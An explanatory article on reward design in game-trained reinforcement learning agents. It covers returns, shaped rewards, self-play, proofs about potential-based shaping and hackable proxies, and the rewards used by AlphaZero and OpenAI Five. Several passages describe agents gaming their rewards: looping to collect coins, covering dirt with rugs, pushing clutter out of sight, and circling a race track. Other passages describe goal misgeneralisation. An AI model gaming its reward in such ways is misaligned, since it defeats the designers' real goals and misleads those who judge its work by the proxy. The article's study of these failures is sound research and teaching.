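# Reward design and the limits of transfer in game-trained reinforcement learning agents

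## Rewards, self-play and transfer explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total. Researchers have tested it on games since the checkers programs of the 1950s, because games have exact rules and clear results, and a computer can play them millions of times. Reinforcement learning agents have beaten top professionals at Go, poker and several video games.

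However, someone has to write the reward rule, and a rule that looks sensible can produce play that nobody wanted. Skill learned in one game is also hard to transfer to another. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that strong play in one game and transfer to another are separate achievements.

### Observation, action, reward

A simple example is a game on a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. A token starts on square 2, and the game ends when it reaches the treasure on square 4 or the pit on square 0. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, a picture of the row) and picks an action, left or right. The game then moves the token and sends back a reward and a new observation. The reward is a number, and the rule that sets it after each step or at the end of a game is called the reward function. In this game the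 reward is +1 for reaching the treasure, -1 for reaching the pit and 0 for any other step. One complete game is called an episode.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole episode, and that score is the return: the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third steps, the return is

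r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the treasure takes two steps and returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that dithers (right, left, right, right) collects the same treasure on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route, and it keeps the sum finite in games that never end.

The agent aims to maximize its return, which can mean giving up reward now. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves a crowd of users while its battery runs low. Staying above the crowd earns the most right then, but leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

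One common way to learn is to keep an estimate of the return that each square leads to, and to correct it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next square - old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks right twice to the treasure. After that first game, the estimate for square 3 is 0.5, but the estimate for square 2 is still 0 because square 3 had no value yet when the token arrived there. After a second identical game, the estimates are 0.75 for square 3 and 0.225 for square 2. With more games, they approach 1 and 0.9. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy directly, making moves that preceded an unusually high return more probable. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers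 that determine its output.

### Why designers pay for more than winning

The five-square game uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. So does the card game Big 2, in which four players race to empty their hands. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) built a version for training agents. When a game ends, the winner gains one point for every card left in the other players' hands, and each other player loses one point for every card they still hold.

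An outcome reward is hard to cheat but slow to learn from. A game of Go may last 150 moves or more and yield a single number at the end. Working out which moves deserve credit is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues stress in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell a lucky result from a well-judged one. They describe a small problem in which only the first choice affects the outcome. The later choices also precede every success, so a method that credited all the choices equally would be wrong about most of them.

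A beginner may also never win. If a game requires twenty correct choices in a row between left and right, a player who chooses at random wins about once in a million games, and every episode before the first win gives a reward of zero. If the designers add a small reward for each correct choice, the agent has something to learn from in its first minute. An outcome reward with added rewards for intermediate events is called a shaped reward.

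Sometimes designers cannot reward what they want because it is too rare or too hard to measure, so they use a proxy reward instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in AI systems, gives the example of a household robot whose designers want a clean house and reward it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can earn that reward by pushing things under the table.

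### Self-play

An agent for a competitive game needs opponents to train against. Human experts are scarce and play slowly, and the agent has little left to learn from a fixed program once it can beat it. Self-play avoids these limits by training the agent against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way, as did OpenAI Five, an agent for the team video game Dota 2.

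In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the two improve together and their matches stay roughly even. This matters when the reward depends on the outcome, because a beginner who only plays a master loses every game, and a constant -1 carries no information about which moves were less bad. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, identifies this constant match in skill as the advantage of self-play. Dharna and colleagues, drawing on an interview with David Silver of DeepMind, describe the result as small discoveries stacked on one another millions of times.

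Patwa trained three versions of the same Big 2 agent for 320,000 games each. The first played against current copies of itself, the second against saved earlier copies, and the third only against "Smart", a player that follows hand-written rules. Each version then played 1,000 games against three Smart players, where an equally skilled player would win 25%. The version trained against current copies won 43.5%, the one trained against earlier copies 40.6%, and the one trained against Smart 37.8%. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same narrow set of positions.

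The ranking is uncertain. Patwa trained each version only once, and chance alone moves percentages like these by a point or two over 1,000 games. The self-play agent also played all four seats and learned from each, while the agent facing Smart played only one. Self-play therefore produced about four times as many decisions to learn from in the same number of games, which may explain some of its lead.

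Self-play is simplest in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, so an agent's copy can earn reward by exploiting any weakness in the agent. Even then, beating an earlier version does not necessarily mean the agent has improved. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a game non-transitive if strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always learns to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any stronger. A common precaution is to include older versions among the agent's training opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions so that it would not forget how to handle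 varied play.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can play with great skill and still do the wrong thing, and this happens in two ways that call for different repairs.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that fails the true objective. Return to the five squares, and suppose the designers want the agent to explore. They put a coin worth 0.2 on square 1, and the game replaces the coin each time the token leaves. There is no time limit. From square 2 the agent can step left for the coin, step back, and repeat this forever, for a return of

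0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05

Walking to the treasure returns 0.9, which is less than the agent gets by collecting the coin repeatedly. The best policy under this reward function therefore never touches the treasure, and better training only makes the agent more reliable at collecting coins. If the coin is worth 0.1, the loop returns about 0.53, and walking to the treasure is again the better policy. The flaw could be that the coin's reward is too large or that the game puts the coin back. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction in their real cases, between agents that exploit a badly specified reward and agents that break a limit the developers believed the environment enforced.

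Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. For example, a game might have treasure at one end and a pit at the other, with their positions swapped at random from game to game and a lamp always beside the treasure. The agent learns to walk to the correct end every time. If someone then moves the lamp to the pit, the agent walks into the pit. It had learned to go to the lamp, which in training earned exactly the same return as going to the treasure.

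The reward function correctly gives -1 for the pit, but the training games never distinguished between the two policies. Training games with the lamp in other places would help, but changing the rewards would not. A developer who watches the coin collector during training can see that something is wrong, whereas the lamp follower plays perfectly until the lamp moves.

Both differ from a simple loss of skill, where an agent in a new setting fails to pursue any goal competently and, for example, wanders back and forth. Many transfer failures are of this simpler kind.

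### Four distances of transfer

Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer is more surprising the further apart the tasks are, so it helps to distinguish four distances between them.

The nearest transfer target is an altered version of the same game, such as chess from an unusual starting position or a video game with a new level. Luo and colleagues note that a new map usually leaves the controls and rules unchanged, while a new mode of the same game can change the rewards, the opponents or how the world responds. The next target is a different game, such as Go for an agent trained on chess. Success in a different game does not necessarily show that the agent understands any unfamiliar rules, because two video games may share a skill, such as navigation, that the agent can reuse. A text or reasoning task, such as a math word problem, is further away,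 and a physical or scientific task, such as moving a robot arm or planning an experiment, is the furthest.

The strictest test of transfer, however similar or different the new task is, is zero-shot transfer: performance on the new task with no further training on it. A weaker test allows some training on the new task and measures whether the agent learns faster, or ends up performing better, than an agent trained from scratch.

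The zero-shot test is impossible for many game agents beyond the first distance. Patwa describes an earlier Big 2 agent that took in the state of the game as 412 bits and chose from a fixed list of 1,695 plays. Such a network cannot be tested on chess or on questions in English, because its inputs and outputs only fit Big 2.

### Weights or method

When a game-playing system is reported to "also work" elsewhere, its developers may have reused the trained weights, and with them whatever the agent learned. They may instead have reused only the training method, running it again from the start with a new reward function and new experience. Luo and colleagues call the first parameter sharing and the second algorithm reuse.

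DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside it. Its developers used the same training settings on more than 150 tasks, but they trained a separate model and policy for each one, so no skill carried over from one task to another. AlphaZero was also trained separately for each of its games. These results are evidence that the training methods are general, but they don't show whether anything an agent learns in one game is useful in another.

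Shared weights also do not prove that a network will transfer to a new game. One network may play forty games well because its developers trained it on all forty. Showing transfer to a forty-first requires testing the network on a game that the developers kept out of training.

### Six factors that can differ

When an agent fails on a new task, at least six things may have changed between the training game and that task. We call these the transfer factors.

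- Observations: a racing game keeps its track and its physics, but new graphics replace the ones the agent trained on.
- Controls: an agent that learned to press one of eight buttons must now steer with a mouse.
- Rules: a variant of chess lets pawns move backwards.
- Reward: a driving game that used to pay for speed now pays for saving fuel.
- Opponents: a poker agent that has only met copies of itself sits down with beginners who bluff at random.
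- Simulator access: an agent that practised on millions of simulated games moves to a laboratory where each trial takes a day.

These six factors are candidate explanations for a low score on a new task, but the score alone does not show which are responsible. Moving from chess to a robot arm changes all six at once. Even a small change can involve more than one, because the right action on a familiar-looking screen may be different once a rule or an objective has changed. A test isolates a factor only if it changes that factor and holds the other five constant.

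Help from developers can also hide a factor. Luo and colleagues compare agents that operate a keyboard and mouse with agents that send ready-made commands, such as an instruction to walk to a named place. Agents that send commands may appear to transfer well because the developers have already handled the controls for them.

The choice between reusing weights and reusing the training method also depends partly on access to a simulator, a program that computes what would follow from an action. In a game, the simulator is the game itself. Patwa's agents trained in 7 to 13 hours on a laptop because simulating a hand of cards takes very little computation. If a new task has a simulator that needs similarly little computation, developers can train new weights when the old ones fail. Without one, reusing the method also takes substantial resources.

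## What has been proved about choosing a reward

Proofs about rewards apply to every game that meets their premises. Most assume that the game is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step. Real game training violates at least one premise of each theorem below, and the consequences range from slight to serious.

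### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

The coin in the five-square game was a bonus that changed the best policy from reaching the treasure to collecting coins. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses can never do this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually reflects how promising the state looks. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

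F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that reaches a state of higher potential gains a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when the potential falls.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

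γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has potential zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀). The total is the same in a game that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards zero. The agent's actions do not affect the starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's expected return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

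In a race around a circular track with targets A, B and C, a bonus of 10 per target gives an agent 30 on every lap, so it may do better by circling forever than by finishing, as one did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Suppose the targets instead have potentials of 0, 10 and 20. With γ = 1, the agent receives 10 from A to B, 10 from B to C, and −20 from C back to A, for a total of zero. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards are 9, 8 and −20, and their discounted sum is also zero (9 + 7.2 − 16.2). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the theorem to a similar failure from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles to collect a bonus for progress.

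Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that does not have this form, there is some game in which no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular game. For example, walking to the treasure remained the best policy when the coin was worth 0.1. But the designer has to check that game, and the rewards that OpenAI Five received for intermediate events came with no general guarantee that they would leave the best policy unchanged.

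The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a badly chosen potential "can slow learning arbitrarily". Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. It shows that, for several standard algorithms, adding the bonuses produces the same updates as using the potentials to set the agent's initial estimates. A potential therefore acts as a first guess about the value of each state, and the agent needs time to correct a wrong guess.

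Game training can violate the premises in several ways. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that terminal states need a potential of zero. If a time limit ends the game in a state with a nonzero potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains and rewards the agent for ending in a high-potential state. The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* (2020), which trains several agents to meet a specification, used 1.0 for the bonuses and 0.95 for learning in most experiments, but reported that the effect was negligible.

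The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Later work extended it to potentials that change over time, but some extensions failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 paper proposed a way to convert any bonus into potential-based form, and that a 2022 paper showed the conversion could change the best policy. Whatever the potential, deep networks often settle on a good but suboptimal policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that this policy will be as good as the one they would have reached without the bonuses.

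The theorem's most important limit is that potential-based bonuses preserve the best policies for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A sensor rewarded the agent for cells that did not look dirty, and potential-based bonuses guided it towards the dirt and the bin. The agent learned to put rugs over the dirt. It finished with 23 of a possible 24 cells looking clean and nothing delivered to the bin. The experiment used a single layout, but the theorem predicts that good bonuses would not help, because covering the dirt was already among the best policies for the sensor's reward.

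### Several players

With several players there may be no single best policy, since what works depends on the others. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, and that no other form of bonus does so in every game. Because the bonus terms cancel when summed, they shift each player's return by a constant whatever anyone does, so they don't change how much a player gains or loses by switching policy.

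The bonus must depend on the state alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise with the prisoner's dilemma. In its example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player also receives the other's reward as a bonus, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 5 for a mixed outcome. A designer may well want the result, but it is a different game, in which mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

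A bonus that preserves a game's equilibria can still change which one the players reach. *SAT-MARL* notes that potential-based bonuses can raise or lower the performance of a group of learners, depending on the game and the potential.

### Why win or lose is enough for two players

A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss needs no bonus to define a sensible goal when two players have opposite interests. Let J(π, σ) be the first player's expected return when that player uses policy π and the opponent uses σ. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a finite game of this kind,

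max over π of min over σ of J(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of J(π, σ)

Both sides equal a number called the minimax value. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against the strongest possible opponent, and the right side is the most a perfect opponent has to concede. A player with an equilibrium policy is guaranteed at least this value on average against any opponent, including those that never appeared in training.

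A policy's exploitability is the minimax value minus the policy's return against the opponent that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax value is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best opponent always plays paper. The player then loses half the time and wins a quarter of the time, for a return of −0.25 and an exploitability of 0.25. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

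Self-play works well here because each copy gains from the other's mistakes, but bonuses can weaken the incentive to exploit them. For instance, if both players earn gold without taking it from each other, two copies can both raise their returns by not fighting.

Practical training falls short of the theory. Self-play may not approach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors. Researchers also can't compute exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, because they would have to find the best possible opponent. Any strong opponent they do find gives only a lower bound. Discounting also changes the goal slightly. With γ = 0.99, a win on move 50 is worth about 0.61 and a win on move 150 about 0.22, so an agent would prefer an even chance of winning on move 50 or drawing to a certain win on move 150.

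With more players, much of the protection disappears. Rewards in Patwa's version of Big 2 sum to zero across the four players, but three of them can still play in a way that hurts the fourth, and an equilibrium policy does not guarantee that player a fixed result.

Games with mixed interests pose a different problem because separately trained agents may learn incompatible equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. An agent trained with a copy of itself may learn to keep left perfectly and then crash into one that learned to keep right. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* identifies a class of games with mixed interests in which independent learners converge to an equilibrium at a known rate. The class includes games in which all players share one reward, and games in which each player receives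 a shared reward plus a term that depends only on its own action. Even in these games, convergence does not ensure that agents from separate training runs learn the same convention.

### When a proxy can be hacked

All of this supposes that the designers can reward what they want. If they use a proxy reward, they would like an assurance that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this wish into a definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under one reward function and J₂ the expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given game and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

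J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some change of policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. They are equivalent if they rank all policies identically, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. A pair cannot be hackable if the two rewards are equivalent or if one of them is trivial, which leaves the question of whether any other safe proxies exist.

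Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is not hackable if the robot's choices are deterministic, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing else scores 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

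Their main theorem shows that this holds generally in finite games with Markov rewards. Any two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable if the policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Limiting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still contain open sets.

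The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies includes the changed policy if the change is small enough.

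The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite game. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, such a set has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the premises by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. An unhackable proxy can rate two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one higher, but it never reverses a ranking. The proof that one exists does not guarantee that the designers' own proxy is unhackable.

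The definition is much stricter than requiring only that the best policy stay the same. In the five-square game with a coin worth 0.1, the loop returns about 0.53. An agent that moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 and reaches the treasure on the tenth step returns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The bonus therefore ranks the loop above the slower agent, although the loop never reaches the treasure. This makes the pair hackable even though the best policy is unchanged. Potential-based bonuses avoid this because they preserve the whole ranking.

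Even when a proxy is hackable, training may not find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts cases of little concern, such as a complicated policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find. The theorem may not even apply to game training, because it assumes that the available policies contain an open set. Go has far more positions than any network has weights, so a network cannot adjust its move in each position independently, and the policies it can represent probably contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite policy sets of this sort sometimes allow safe proxies and sometimes do not, so whether a given proxy is hackable or safe remains unproven.

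Recent work gets firmer guarantees by comparing fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only a trusted reference policy with the best policy under a repaired proxy reward, and proves that the latter is no worse than the reference under the true reward. This does not rule out the true reward falling while the proxy rises at some point during optimization.

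*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to agents that train inside an imperfect model of a game. Even if the reward is right, two models that assign different probabilities to what happens next will in general rank some policies in opposite orders. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities are off by at most δ, one policy cannot beat another by more than about δ/(1 − γ)² in the model and lose to it by more than that in reality. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 1, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which equals the maximum return, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. An agent that trains on the game's own program has δ = 0 unless it is then used in a different environment.

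### Goals that a reward can and cannot express

A perfect reward may also not exist. The reward hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible courses of play. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

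One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. The reward cannot depend on the previous move, so it cannot favour consistency. The same problem arises in a smaller game that alternates between two rooms whatever the player does. The player must press button 1 in one room and button 2 in the other, in either order. A policy's return is the sum of one part for its choice in the first room and another for its choice in the second. The two acceptable policies together use each button once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies get the maximum return, both unacceptable ones must get it too.

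Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. Adding the last move to the state also solves the grid example. Game developers can often do this, since the game's program can record anything that has happened.

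In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between possible histories, including uncertain ones, and prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: the preferences compare every pair of options, contain no cycles, do not reverse when both options are mixed with the same third one, and have no infinitely large gaps. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event. This factor acts as the discount, which can therefore differ between events.

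The two-button task violates the fifth axiom because the better choice in the second room depends on the first room. Limits on risk can violate the others. Suppose a designer wants the fastest racing policy that crashes in at most 5% of races. The designer then prefers a steady policy that crashes in 2% of races to a fast one that crashes in 8%. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each race is replaced with a crash-free parade. The crash rates fall to 1% and 4%, so both policies meet the limit and the designer prefers the fast one. Mixing the same third option into both policies has reversed the preference, so no single reward can represent it.

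Winning a board game satisfies all five axioms, so expressing that goal as a reward is not difficult. The results matter more for goals such as playing safely or in a consistent style. Other languages for goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with temporal logic, which describes whole courses of play, and shows that each can express some rankings that the other cannot.

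Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments with the same states and actions, yet have no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for transfer because a change in the rules may require a new reward even if the designers' goal stays the same.

### Why similar games can still be hard to generalise across

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proved that similarity between versions of a game does not guarantee that an agent can learn one policy for all of them, even if the designers have a correct reward for every version.

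The condition, called Weak Proximity, has three parts. All versions of the game have the same states and actions. In every state, each action's reward and the probabilities of what follows differ only slightly between versions. One policy is optimal or nearly optimal in every version when play begins from the start. Each game lasts H steps, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

If rewards differ per step by far less than 1/H, where H is the number of steps in a game, generalising is trivial. In a game of 100 steps, rewards that differ by 0.0001 per step change any policy's return by at most 0.01, so a policy trained on one version does well on all of them. At 0.01 per step, the differences can add up to the full range of returns. Malik and colleagues constructed families of games of this second kind in which finding a good common policy takes a number of simulator queries that grows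 exponentially, as the smaller of |A|ᴴ and 2ᵈ, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. A policy counts as good if it comes within a quarter of the best simple policy's average return. With two actions, 50 steps and enough features, finding one takes on the order of 10¹⁵ queries.

A simple search quickly finds a best policy for any single game in the family. But each game has its own good routes, and the small differences in reward make it hard to pick out the one route that is good in every game from exponentially many others. An agent that trains first and adapts later would need exponentially many queries during training to solve a new game significantly faster than from scratch.

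The proof shows that a difference in the reward or the rules alone can make generalisation hard, without any of the other four transfer factors. In the main theorem only the reward differs between versions, and in a companion result only the rules differ. Observations and controls stay the same, there are no opponents, and the agent may query the simulator in any state.

Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including those it would never reach itself. If all versions also have the same deterministic rules, a simple algorithm finds a good common policy with a manageable number of queries. At each step it tries every action in a sample of versions, estimates the best return still available after each, and picks the action with the highest average. Under Weak Proximity, that action may be a poor choice, because the best continuation may differ between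 versions and no single policy can follow them all.

The hardness result concerns the worst case. Malik and colleagues built their games to hide the common policy, whereas the levels of a commercial game usually share visible regularities that an agent can exploit, such as keys that open doors. Real agents also face changes that the theorem excludes, including new graphics and new controls. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular agent generalises to a particular set of levels.

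## The rewards used in well-known game agents

The developers of the best-known game agents chose very different rewards. Some rewarded only the result and guided the agent's earlier play in other ways, while others rewarded many events during the game. Their papers often give enough detail to recompute the rewards by hand.

### AlphaZero rewards only the result

AlphaZero receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. When a game of self-play ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² for positions from that game. If v was 0.2 in a position and the player to move went on to win,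 the squared error is 0.64. The target is the same z at move 5 and at move 150, with no discounting, so a slow win counts as much as a quick one.

AlphaZero uses search to ease the credit assignment problem. Before each move it explores many possible continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which ones to explore further. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured. Every position therefore provides a training target for the next move, even though the reward arrives only at the end of the game. This works because a program can compute the exact position that results from any move in a board game.

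Earlier chess programs scored positions with hand-written rules. Stockfish, a champion program, used features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Like a shaped reward, such a score contains expert opinion about what tends to lead to a win. AlphaZero learned its own estimates instead, and in a 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017 it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. An outcome reward was even more useful in Go because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful hand-written rules for judging positions.

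Even this simple reward involves a choice about draws. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, estimated the probability of winning, which is enough in a game without draws. AlphaZero's reward makes a guaranteed draw as good as an even chance of winning or losing. In a tournament that gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the gamble would be better because it averages 1.5 points. An agent for that tournament would need a different reward, although the rules of chess would be the same.

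Later agents for board and card games can still learn from the result alone, as Patwa's Big 2 agents did in 2026.

### OpenAI Five pays for 21 kinds of event

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Heroes gain gold and experience during the game, which make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five makes roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero, and it has no search to guide them. Its developers therefore used a shaped reward with 21 entries, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists in full. These are some of them:

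| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Regaining all health from zero | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
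| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | The hero |

The −0.6 for killing an enemy hero corrects for double counting, because the agent also receives separate rewards for the gold and experience that a kill brings. For example, a kill that brings 300 gold and 300 points of experience gives rewards of 1.8 and 0.6. The correction reduces the total from 2.4 to 1.8, so the agent still gains from the kill. The −0.16 for a final blow works in the same way and leaves a total of about 0.4.

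Health has a curved value, so the same wound costs more when a hero is already weak. If x is the fraction of health remaining, its value is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

This value is 1 at full health, about 0.72 at half health and 0 at death. With a weight of 2, falling from full to half health reduces the reward by about 0.56, and falling from half to zero reduces it by about 1.44. The developers set this curve once and never tuned it.

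They then adjusted these raw rewards in three ways.

Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the five enemy heroes, so the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero. Two copies of the agent playing each other therefore cannot both gain reward by gathering gold in peace, and hurting the enemy earns reward in itself. For example, when an enemy hero dies, it receives −1, which lowers the enemy average by 0.2 and adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the other team.

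**Decay over the game.** Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so late fights and purchases produce much larger rewards than early ones. Training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. The developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 at minute 10, 0.36 at minute 20 and about 0.13 at minute 40. Unlike a discount factor, it depends on the game clock and not on how far ahead the agent is looking. It also makes winning relatively more important as time passes. A barracks is nominally worth more than a win, but at minute 40 it pays only about 0.78, while a win still pays 5.

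**Team spirit.** If a hero gets a reward only for its own actions, it may neglect its team. If all five heroes share every reward equally, each gets paid for things it had nothing to do with, which makes good actions harder to identify. The developers used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to choose a point between these extremes. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average across its team, the hero receives

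rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose a hero gains 200 gold at minute 20, team spirit is 0.8, and everyone else gains nothing. The gold is worth 200 × 0.006 × 0.36 = 0.432 before sharing. The team average is 0.432 / 5 = 0.0864, so the hero receives

0.2 × 0.432 + 0.8 × 0.0864 ≈ 0.156

Each of the four teammates receives 0.8 × 0.0864, or about 0.069. The team's total is still 0.432, because sharing only moves reward between heroes. Nothing is subtracted from this team because the enemies had gained nothing, but each enemy hero loses 0.0864.

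The developers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. In smaller experiments, a value of 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, and 0.5 did best somewhat later. The developers suggest that heroes first need clear feedback on their own fighting and learn to cooperate afterwards.

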